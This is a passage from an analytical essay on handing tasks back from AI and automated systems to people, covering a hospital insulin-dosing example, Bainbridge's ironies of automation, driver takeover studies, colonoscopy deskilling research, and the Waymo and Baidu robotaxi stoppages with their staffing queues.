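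Some employees objected to the loss of privacy. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) reports that one tester learned only after a call that a person had made it, and worried about information shared on the assumption that only the AI would handle it. Meta assured employees that the contractors had a lot of training in data safety, and one employee replied that training is not a security mechanism. The vice-president conceded that starting the test without proper disclosures had been "a miss" and said Meta had withdrawn the feature for now. A company spokesman called employees' response overwhelmingly positive and said any release would come with proper disclosures.

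Neither report describes a data leak or says how many calls went to contractors. The worry extends beyond Meta. Shivam notes in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* that a person who steps in to complete an online purchase may see the customer's address and payment details. Such transfers can also be frequent. In 2019, 15 per cent of the calls that Google's telephone agent, Duplex, began by itself needed a person to intervene.

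The risk is smaller if the summary contains only what the next step requires. A contractor who books a haircut needs a telephone number, a name and a time, but does not need the conversation in which the user asked for the booking. For an errand like this, the user can also choose in advance whether a human makes the call or no one does.

A hospital can leave out less information, because a missing line about kidney disease could lead to the wrong dose. It also cannot ask an unconscious patient for permission, but it can decide beforehand which staff may see which parts of a record. The nurse in charge already has access to her patients' records, but a temporary nurse who arrives during an outage may not. Unless someone has arranged access for her, she could receive a case she cannot read.

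### Responsibility between the alert and the acceptance

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends an explicit transfer of authority, with a record of whether the recipient assumed control. A button marked "accept" is a poor test of this, since a busy nurse may press it to stop the noise. In the example, the nurse in charge has to type in the rate shown on the pump before she can accept the case. She does so at 03:07. This takes a few seconds and has the same purpose as repeating the main points in I-PASS.

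Seven minutes have now passed since the alert, and it is less clear who was responsible for the dose during that time. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes a handover between health professionals as a transfer of information and accountability. Software can pass on information, but it has no accountability to transfer. The hospital chose to let the software set the dose, so the hospital should answer for that dose until a person has accepted the case. In practice the bedside nurse may also have to answer for it, because she has a general duty to her patients, possibly before she has the information to choose a dose herself.

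*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that after an accident in an automated system, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct display of the water level they needed, so they inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that the coverage paid too little attention to the design of the control room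 and to managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Her cases come from older automation, and she chose them to illustrate the pattern, so they do not show how often it occurs. They suggest what a handback log should contain. Suppose the patient comes to harm at 03:05 and the log shows only that the system alerted the bedside nurse at 03:00. The nurse appears to have neglected him for five minutes, although she was with another patient and may not have seen the alert. Recording separately when the system sent the alert, when the nurse opened the summary and when she accepted the case would show who had been able to act.

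If staff become responsible for a case only when they accept it, they could be tempted to leave difficult cases unaccepted. The three-minute limit reduces this risk because an unaccepted alert then moves to someone else. Staff should also be able to decline a case and give a reason, which sends it to the next person immediately. A nurse in the middle of a resuscitation can then decline quickly, so the patient with the insulin drip does not have to wait the full three minutes for the alert to move on.

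### Standing down, recording and returning the work

At 03:07 the software loses the ability to change the rate. In the example it goes on standby instead of switching off completely, so it still reads the sensor and keeps the log. This makes it easier to return control to the software later, because it has an unbroken series of readings. Standby would be the wrong choice after a suspected cyberattack or if the software's calculations were in doubt. The screen must show clearly that the nurse now controls the dose. Otherwise a colleague who sees the software running may think it still controls the dose.

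The log should record the software version, what the software proposed, what the pump did, who accepted the case and when. All the clocks have to agree. If the pump's clock is half an hour behind the software's, the records may show the nurse's first change before the software's last one, and staff may be unable to tell which dose the patient was receiving at a given time. Handbacks that end well are also worth reviewing. If the nurse in charge had accepted at 03:14, the patient would have been unharmed, but with only one minute to spare. The University of York guidance recommends that hospitals review such near misses through their existing safety procedures.

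The hospital needs to set criteria in advance for returning the work to the software. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a robot resume only after the original problem is resolved and someone has renewed its authority, and that designers limit repeated attempts at automatic recovery. In the example, the doctor finds an infection, starts antibiotics and orders the higher dose. By two in the afternoon, the patient's glucose has been in range for four hours and he needs only 3 units an hour. A nurse checks the sensor against a blood sample and enters all the insulin staff have given by hand. The doctor then approves the return, and the nurse watches the first hour closely.

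The hospital also lets the software take over again only when the patient needs no more than 3 units an hour, which is below the soft limit of 4. If the software could resume at 3.9, a small rise in the patient's needs would set off another warning within minutes, and staff might have to take the case back before they had finished recording its return to the software.

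## Can the person who takes over act well and in time?

The nurse in charge accepted the insulin case seven minutes after the alert, but she could still choose the wrong dose. She may not have been following this patient's glucose. She may have worked out insulin rates by hand for years but not since the software arrived, or she may have joined the ward later and never done it.

The right remedy depends on why the person taking over is unprepared. A clear summary, and time to read it, can help a nurse who hasn't been following the case, but they do little for one who is out of practice. A short refresher may help that nurse, but it won't be enough for someone who never learned the task.

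### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described all of these difficulties in industrial control rooms, where a machine runs the process and a human operator takes over in abnormal conditions. Bainbridge argues that designers may see the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can, but still leave people the tasks they cannot think how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and step in when it fails.

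Stepping in takes manual skill, which fades without use. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the change is smooth. Inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the process swings around its target. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may control the process like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

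Knowledge also fades without use. People recall most easily what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge expected people to remember little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. She also reported a worry that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

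Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to act the moment automatic control fails has no time to do this and must decide with very little information.

Watching the machine more closely does little to solve the problem. Bainbridge cited research showing that when little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot monitor it effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators write down the readings at intervals, but she pointed out that people can do this without noticing what the numbers are. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training,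 because their operators rarely get to practise.

Bainbridge drew on studies of industrial plants and aircraft, and she did not test her argument as a whole. It applies to newer AI systems only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close because the argument requires only that people stop doing a task and are later expected to do it. A hospital cannot use it to predict how much skill its nurses will lose, or how soon.

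Written procedures only partly solve this problem. Bainbridge observed that employers train operators to follow instructions, then rely on them to improvise because no procedure covers every fault. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to her paper, argues that safety specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as something to remove, although few of their solutions would work without it. On this view, a checklist can help a nurse get started, but she still needs to understand enough to notice when it doesn't fit the patient.

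### How quickly drivers take over

Driving research probably has the most direct measurements of how long people take to return to a task they have stopped following. For *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) put 26 drivers in a simulated automated car. The drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system, and took back control when prompted, in non-emergency conditions. They took longer when they had been reading, and their times varied more.

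The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, according to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At the simulated speed of 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer one. The researchers concluded that designers should plan for the whole range of times, not just the average (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017). The ten-second allowance that Wintersberger and colleagues cite would have been too short for the slowest driver.

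That driver may not have needed all 25.7 seconds, because nothing dangerous was about to happen and somebody reading a newspaper may finish the paragraph before taking over. The experiment measured how long people take when they see no reason to hurry. The result is useful for planned transfers, such as at a motorway exit, but is weaker evidence of how fast people could react if they had to.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compared average takeover times from 129 studies of cars that could at least steer and control their own speed while the driver supervised. It found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was more urgent and when the alert was a sound or a vibration instead of only a light or a message. They took longer when they were using a handheld device or doing any other task that occupied their eyes. Age had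 no consistent effect.

Drivers who had already been through one takeover in the same experiment were quicker the next time, so even a single rehearsal may help. Takeover times also varied more when the average was longer. If one kind of handback takes longer on average than another, its slowest people probably fall further behind the average, and a fixed safety margin that suits the quicker kind may be too small for the slower one.

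An average can hide the cases that lead to harm. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) caution that individual drivers may have taken much longer than the averages in the meta-analysis, and that collisions come from the outliers. Suppose a hospital tests ten nurses on a handback that they must complete within 15 minutes. Nine take 4 minutes and one takes 24. The average is 6 minutes, well within the limit, but one patient in ten would have waited too long.

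### Hands on the wheel and understanding

Martens and Zhang add that the meta-analysis examined how quickly drivers took over, not how well they then drove. A frightened driver who grabs the wheel and swerves into the next lane may have a short takeover time. In Wintersberger and colleagues' terms, this handover is sufficient but not full, because the driver doesn't know what is in the next lane.

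The gap between taking over and understanding the situation may be much longer in a hospital than in a car. In the insulin example, the nurse in charge typed in the pump's rate, which proved that she had looked at the pump but not that she knew why the patient's glucose was rising. She might need another quarter of an hour to read his notes, check for signs of infection and ask what he had eaten. If the hospital records only when she accepted the case, it will report a seven-minute handback, even if nobody understood the patient's condition until more than twenty minutes after the alert. It would be better to measure the time from the alert to the first well-founded decision, although somebody would have to judge which decisions were well founded.

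To understand the situation, the person taking over also needs to know what the system had taken into account. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American drivers of partly automated cars, 12 of whom drove Teslas. The drivers had formed their own theories of what their cars could detect, but had little means of checking them. One thought the car would avoid only objects that looked like traffic cones, and another thought it could not detect the road beyond the crest of a hill.

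These were interviews, not takeover tests, so they cannot show that a wrong theory makes a takeover slower or more dangerous. But a nurse could easily make a similar guess. If she wrongly assumes that the software has already allowed for the patient's steroids, she may misread the doses in the log even though she understands the patient well.

### Does skill fade? The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

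Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The AI was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years.

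Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations on days without AI in the three months after. The fall of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

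The researchers suspect that doctors who grow used to the software become less attentive when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them. In their own study, however, the researchers used existing records and did not assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else could have caused the fall.

Workload is the most obvious alternative explanation for the fall in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. In Science Media Centre Spain's collection of expert reactions, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that tiredness or hurry alone might have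 caused doctors to find fewer adenomas. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. She also thinks the two groups of patients probably still differed after the adjustment.

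Lost skill alone does not easily explain the results on days with AI. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of 734 examinations, more than on days without AI but less than before the software arrived. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which the rate was 44.7 per cent with AI and 36.7 per cent without it, so one would expect a rise from the earlier rate. The doctors may have become less attentive on both kinds of day, or a change in the patients or the workload may have lowered both rates. The difference between the AI days and the earlier period was also small enough to be due to chance. Sánchez (2026), in the critical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the Polish result as a signal from a single study, which seems about right.

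### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards.

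The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is statistically compatible with no change, but also with a fall of roughly five percentage points, close to the Polish estimate. The studies also examined different situations. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The Norwegian examinations in the last phase took place on average about four months after those in the AI phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

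Even a temporary loss of skill is a problem for handback, because when a system fails without warning, the person who takes over was relying on it the day before. A doctor who examines poorly for the first week without the system and well afterwards could still have a good average over a hundred examinations. Neither study reports on that first week separately, although it matters most after a sudden failure.

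Regular practice without the system ought to help, and a study in Japan offers some support. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years. The centre had AI in half of its examination rooms, so doctors still did some examinations without it. Detection without AI did not decline, and the doctors who had been best at finding adenomas beforehand maintained a higher rate.

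Practice may have preserved their skill, but the study could not test this because it had no comparison group of doctors who always used AI. The doctors may also have improved over the three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. The Polish doctors kept practising too, doing nearly half of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, but their rate still fell. Practice is still a sensible precaution. Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift, or a simulator where that was impractical, but the colonoscopy studies do not establish how much practice is enough.

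The detection rate may be a poor guide to skill. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, notes that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, a hospital that tracked only the overall rate could miss a change in how well its doctors find dangerous growths.

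All of these doctors steered the camera and inspected the bowel themselves, with or without AI. A nurse whose software sets every insulin dose gives up much more of the task. Bainbridge's argument suggests that she would lose more skill, but the colonoscopy studies cannot confirm this.

### People who never learned the task

None of the colonoscopy studies included complete beginners. The Polish doctors had decades of experience, the Japanese study left out examinations by novices, and even the "inexperienced" Norwegian doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. The studies therefore provide little evidence about people who learn a job with AI from the first day, a group that will make up more of the staff each year.

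The less experienced Norwegian doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had AI. After the AI was removed, the rate was 36.3 per cent, but it was hardly better than at the start once the researchers had allowed for differences between individual doctors. The software seems to have improved their results without adding much to their skill. The evidence is thin, because three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. If the pattern is real, a hospital that looked only at results with AI would overestimate how well its newer doctors could work without it.

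An office that decides benefit claims could have the same difficulty. In the AI system's first year, caseworkers who used to work out awards every day can take over when it fails, and the handback may go well. Ten years later, many of them will have left, and their replacements may have read thousands of the system's decisions but never worked out an award from payslips themselves. A successful handback soon after a system arrives is therefore weak evidence about later ones, even if the procedure and the number of staff stay the same.

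### When the AI is better than a fresh expert

A person may do worse than the AI without having lost any skill. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. Doctors without it scored 74 per cent and doctors with it 76 per cent, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. If a hospital relied on such a model and the model stopped working, diagnosis might get worse even if the doctors were alert and well practised.

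This was only one trial, and it used written cases, which are simpler than patients. But it shows why a drop in quality after a handback does not prove that staff have lost skill. Training can bring staff back to the standard they had before the AI, but by then the hospital may expect a higher one. The hospital may have to see fewer patients or ask for second opinions until the system returns.

Practice without AI also means worse care for some patients if the AI really is better. On the figures Zhou cites, doctors working without AI to keep in practice would find an adenoma in about eight fewer patients in every hundred. Simulators avoid this problem, but Bainbridge warned that they cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen.

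When an AI system hands back a case because it has reached its limits, its average score matters less than how it compares with the doctor on that case. A model that diagnoses 92 per cent of ordinary cases correctly may do badly on the rare one it returns, and the doctor may well do better.

### Why takeover times do not carry over between sectors

A driver who takes over in ten seconds is already in the driving seat, with the pedals underfoot and most of the relevant information visible through the windscreen. A nurse may be in another room and, even at the bedside, can't see the patient's kidney function. A caseworker may have gone home. Takeover time depends on these circumstances, so a hospital that used the driver's ten seconds would be assuming that its staff are already in place and can see most of the information they need.

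The sectors also differ in how long a case can wait. Bainbridge thought that a process that could fail within seconds needed a reliable automatic response to failure. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. If operators could leave a process alone for several minutes, they could work out what was happening and shut it down by hand. For failures in between, they could gain time with responses they had practised repeatedly on a realistic simulator.

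Many benefit claims can wait for hours, so a caseworker who hasn't been following a claim can read the whole file before she decides anything. That largely solves the problem of unfamiliarity with the case, but the extra time helps less if she lacks the skill to decide it. If she has never assessed a self-employed claimant's income, she won't learn how from two hours with the file, though she may have time to find a colleague who knows.

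Some findings from driving studies are still worth testing elsewhere. A hospital can reasonably expect staff to respond faster to a sound than to a message on a screen, and their response times to vary widely. It needs to check both expectations, because a nurse may hear dozens of alerts in a shift, while a driver in an experiment hears one. To decide how many minutes to allow for a takeover, the hospital has to time its own staff on realistic cases with the usual interruptions, and give more weight to the slowest times than to the average.

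## What happens when many cases come back at once?

When many cases come back at once, most have to wait, and how long they wait depends more on the number of staff than on their skill. The best-documented example is probably from driverless taxis.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo runs driverless taxis in the city. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also requests remote assistance and waits for a person elsewhere to confirm that it is safe to go.

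Some traffic signals had failed by noon, but Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests from the cars rose well above normal. Answers took longer, and some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and quickly moved its cars to parking places or back to depots. It reopened the next day, except where the power was still off.

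City officials described the evening at a public hearing on 2 March 2026. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, said that trouble with the cars began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco, though it isn't clear which hour she meant. Her dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. A summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The Ukrainian site GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company magazine investigation, adds that emergency calls rose by 40 per cent that day.

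Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Only 829 Waymo cars drove there during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) confuses stops with vehicles when it mentions more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA makes the same mistake.

The count may also overstate that evening's problems. Waymo points out that it includes ordinary waits in heavy traffic, and that it isn't always possible to tell afterwards whether a car needed help. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to move the car in the rest, over 60 in all. Waymo's roadside crews and tow trucks moved most of these cars, and first responders moved two.

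Waymo was slow to release these figures. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January the company declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. It published the count three weeks later, but at the March hearing it still would not say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. That figure would indicate the harm better than the number of stops.

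Most of the stops were not full handbacks. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote assistants do not drive the car but give advice, which its software can use or reject. Only the cars that people moved by hand passed entirely into human control. But a car that won't cross a junction without an answer has to wait for a person, much as a patient does after a handback, so a shortage of staff affects both in the same way.

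In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. KQED reports that Waymo "employs" 70, which understates the workforce because the assistants work in shifts. About half of those on duty are in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The number on duty may have been different on the night of the blackout.

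### Software or management?

In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted the week of the blackout, Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday but sent so many requests for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Waymo had introduced the confirmation check as a precaution when its service was new, and the check had worked well enough in smaller outages.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the episode was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He said the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars had trouble, and he asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

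The two explanations are compatible. Each car requested help and waited, as its designers intended. That rule is cautious for a single car, but in a fleet of hundreds, each request takes up staff time that another car needs. A rule that made the early service safer could therefore bring the later one to a halt. Waymo's managers were responsible for noticing this as the fleet grew, and Koopman's criticism seems fair on that point. It also applies more widely than Waymo's explanation, because dark traffic lights are only one of many things that could make hundreds of cars request help at once.

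In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on transport technology, notes that pictures of the jams show some robotaxis blocking others. Staff may then have to free one car before answering the next car's request can help, and they can't work out the right order if their system treats every car as a separate case. Smith also speculates that poor sorting of requests made the delays longer than the staff shortage alone would have. Waymo has not published enough to settle this.

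### The Wuhan stoppage

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China. They belonged to the technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service, which had more than 1,000 vehicles in the city. The first stopped at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026), and there were some minor collisions. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that nobody was hurt. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic, and a few stayed in their cars for nearly two hours.

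Police blamed a "system failure". A hundred days later, ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributed the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which made the cars stop where they were, as programmed. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Baidu had not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

If this is correct, the two cities had different problems. San Francisco had too few remote staff, although the cars could reach them. In Wuhan the cars could not reach remote staff at all, so only people on the spot could help, however many remote assistants were available.

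Passengers in Wuhan had mixed success in reaching staff. One told reporters that the screen in the car promised staff within five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. The passenger then pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds and left the car. Another needed 30 minutes to reach customer service, according to a journalist quoted by ForkLog (2026). ifeng reports that a passenger on an elevated road got no real help from the emergency button or the telephone and had to wait for the traffic police.

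Stopping on the spot may be a safe state for one car on a quiet street. The Apollo Go cars stopped on busy ring roads, where other drivers hit some of them from behind. Designers deciding where a car may wait therefore need to consider what the road will be like if a hundred others stop at the same moment.

### How a queue gets out of hand

A fleet can quickly overwhelm its staff. Suppose, using invented numbers, a company runs 800 driverless cars and has 70 remote assistants on duty.

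On an ordinary day, each car sends one request per hour of driving, and an assistant needs one minute to answer it. The fleet creates 800 minutes of work an hour, which keeps about 13 assistants busy, so the company may look overstaffed with 70 on duty.

During a blackout, each car sends six requests for every hour it drives, and each request takes an assistant two minutes because the junctions are harder to judge. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would create 9,600 minutes of work an hour, which would take 160 assistants. The 70 on duty can answer 2,100 requests an hour, enough for 350 moving cars. The other 450 cars stand still, with 70 getting help and 380 in the queue. On average, a car drives for ten minutes, waits eleven, gets two minutes of help and then drives on to the next dark signal.

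The work has grown twelvefold, because there are six times as many requests and each takes twice as long. The growth causes little visible trouble at first. If each car created five minutes of work an hour, 67 assistants would be busy and most cars would still get a prompt answer. At twelve minutes, more than half the fleet would have stopped. This may be why Waymo's cars coped for several hours on 20 December and then got into difficulty so quickly.

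The example can't show how many cars stood still at any moment in San Francisco, because Waymo's answer to the commission does not give the number of requests or the time each one took, and Waymo's 70 assistants also served other cities. The calculation also leaves out some ways a queue can make itself longer. For instance, stationary cars block others and slow the traffic, and police and fire crews call about them, which adds to the staff's work.

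### A backlog in a claims office

A backlog of claims is harder to see than a line of stationary cars. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day, of which an AI system closes 800 and staff close 200. If the system stops for five working days and staff keep closing 200 a day, 4,000 claims pile up.

When the system returns, it closes 800 new claims a day as before. Staff have to handle the old ones, perhaps because the system left them half finished and the office can't be sure what it had done. With overtime, staff can close 100 extra claims a day, so they need 40 working days, or eight weeks, to clear one week's backlog. Every further day of stoppage would have added eight more working days.

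A claimant at the end of that queue waits about eight weeks. Many claimants will phone in the meantime to ask what has happened. If the calls take up a quarter of the overtime, that wait grows to nearly eleven weeks.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that people must handle the old claims. If the system can safely take them back and has spare capacity, it may clear them overnight. Finding out in advance which cases the system could resume is useful because those cases may take hours instead of weeks to clear.

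### Reserve staff

The obvious remedy is to have more people ready. At the March hearing, Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that the company could add remote assistants as demand required. His colleague Sam Cooper said that Waymo had improved its staffing for major incidents, but he could not say how many people it had added, according to KQED.

In the invented fleet, the company would need 90 more assistants within the hour, for an event that might happen once in several years. Paying 90 people to wait would be expensive, and they would get very little of the practice that Bainbridge recommended.

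A company can instead borrow staff from its other cities, or from other work. This helps in a local blackout, when the rest of the fleet is running normally, but not if a faulty update stops the cars in every city, because then no city has staff to lend.

Extra people also need the authority to do what the case requires. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only members of Waymo's Event Response Team, all of them in the United States, could move a stopped vehicle. If Waymo had doubled the number of its other assistants, they could have answered more questions about dark traffic signals, but a car that could not continue by itself might have waited just as long. People at the hearing also discussed partnering with firms such as the delivery company DoorDash, whose workers could go to a stalled car, though they would have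 to get there through the same traffic.

When a company has too few staff to handle the cases that come back, other people end up doing the work. Carroll complained that first responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo, and warned that this could delay help for people whose lives are in danger. The fire and police services had not agreed to act as Waymo's backup, and they are least able to do so during a blackout.

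### Ranking by urgency

Ranking requests by urgency can reduce the harm a shortage causes, even though it adds no capacity. Suppose 20 of the 450 stationary cars are blocking fire stations or main roads. If assistants answer requests in order of arrival, these cars wait eleven minutes like the rest. If urgent cars go first, assistants can start on all 20 as soon as they finish their current requests, and the others wait only slightly longer.

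Waymo told the hearing that it was setting up a triage system of this kind. It is hard to know which cases are urgent. A car can report its location, but it may not detect that the vehicle behind it is carrying a patient to hospital. The dispatcher knows this, but on 20 December a dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. Ranking cases therefore requires a separate telephone line with its own staff. State law set a 30-second limit for answering that line from July 2026.

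The claims office can rank cases too. If 400 of its 4,000 claimants have no other income, staff can clear those claims in the first four days instead of coming across them over eight weeks. But staff must first look through all 4,000 files, which takes 200 hours at three minutes each. If the AI system normally does the sorting, the office loses that help when it most needs it. A plain priority marker in each file, which the system updates while it is working, would let staff find the urgent claims without this search.

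An urgency ranking also goes out of date. A family that can manage for two weeks may not manage for eight, so staff must recheck the claims they put last.

### Fewer needless requests

Preventing a request often takes less work than answering it. After the blackout, Waymo added a way to mark a whole region as having no power. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights. One decision by a person at Waymo can now replace hundreds of separate answers. In the invented fleet, cutting requests from six an hour to two would reduce the number of assistants needed from 160 to about 53, so the 70 on duty could cope.

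Removing the check is risky because some of the requests may have been useful. Waymo introduced it to stop cars from crossing when they shouldn't, and without it an assistant can't catch a mistake. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but Waymo has not said how many followed a confirmation, so they do not show that the cars would have crossed as safely without one. A wrong decision can also affect the whole region it covers. Before removing a check, a company ought to look at how often the assistants' answers differed from what the car would have done on its own.

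Reducing questions about traffic lights also doesn't help when cars stop for another reason. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks, and Waymo cars again obstructed the streets. The company blamed extreme congestion. One disabled car had a line of others waiting behind it instead of driving round it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Smith had pointed out this pattern in December. In ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Mayor Daniel Lurie cites reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff did not work as designed that night, so the human backup may have failed too.

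### Staged withdrawal

A company can take vehicles out of service if its staff can't keep up with the fleet. On 20 December Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion.

The order in which a company withdraws its cars affects how many staff it needs. Cooper explained that Waymo did not cancel trips in progress because its protocol is to get passengers to their destinations. That is reasonable, since few people would want to leave a taxi halfway home in a blackout, but a company can still withdraw its empty cars. If half of the hypothetical fleet is empty, parking those cars first reduces the number of assistants needed from 160 to 80. The 70 on duty can nearly manage that workload, which falls further as passengers reach home.

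Taking cars off the road requires time and somewhere to put them. Waymo had begun to send some back at about three o'clock that afternoon because the blackout had cut power to its own depots as well as the traffic lights. A plan that relied on charging or servicing the cars at those depots might therefore have failed.

Withdrawing a service in stages also requires warning. Before a storm on 18 November 2026, Waymo followed the forecast and reduced its San Francisco fleet, according to its statement in The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). It paused the service at about 11 a.m. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down. Fewer cars than usual were on the road, which presumably limited the trouble, but nobody has published a comparison. In Wuhan, the cars had already stopped by the time anyone learned of the fault, so they could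 not be withdrawn in stages.

An office that knows its claims system will close can use the same approach. It can move 100 claims a day from the system to people, wait until they are keeping up, and then move another 100 a day. The pace depends on how fast the office can hire and train caseworkers.

### Stopping new work early

Koopman advised suspending the service at the first sign of trouble. Waymo suspended it nearly an hour after requests surged, and new passengers could presumably still book during that time. Lurie has said he asked Waymo's chief executive to take the cars off the streets, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, but a city can't count on its mayor to do this every time.

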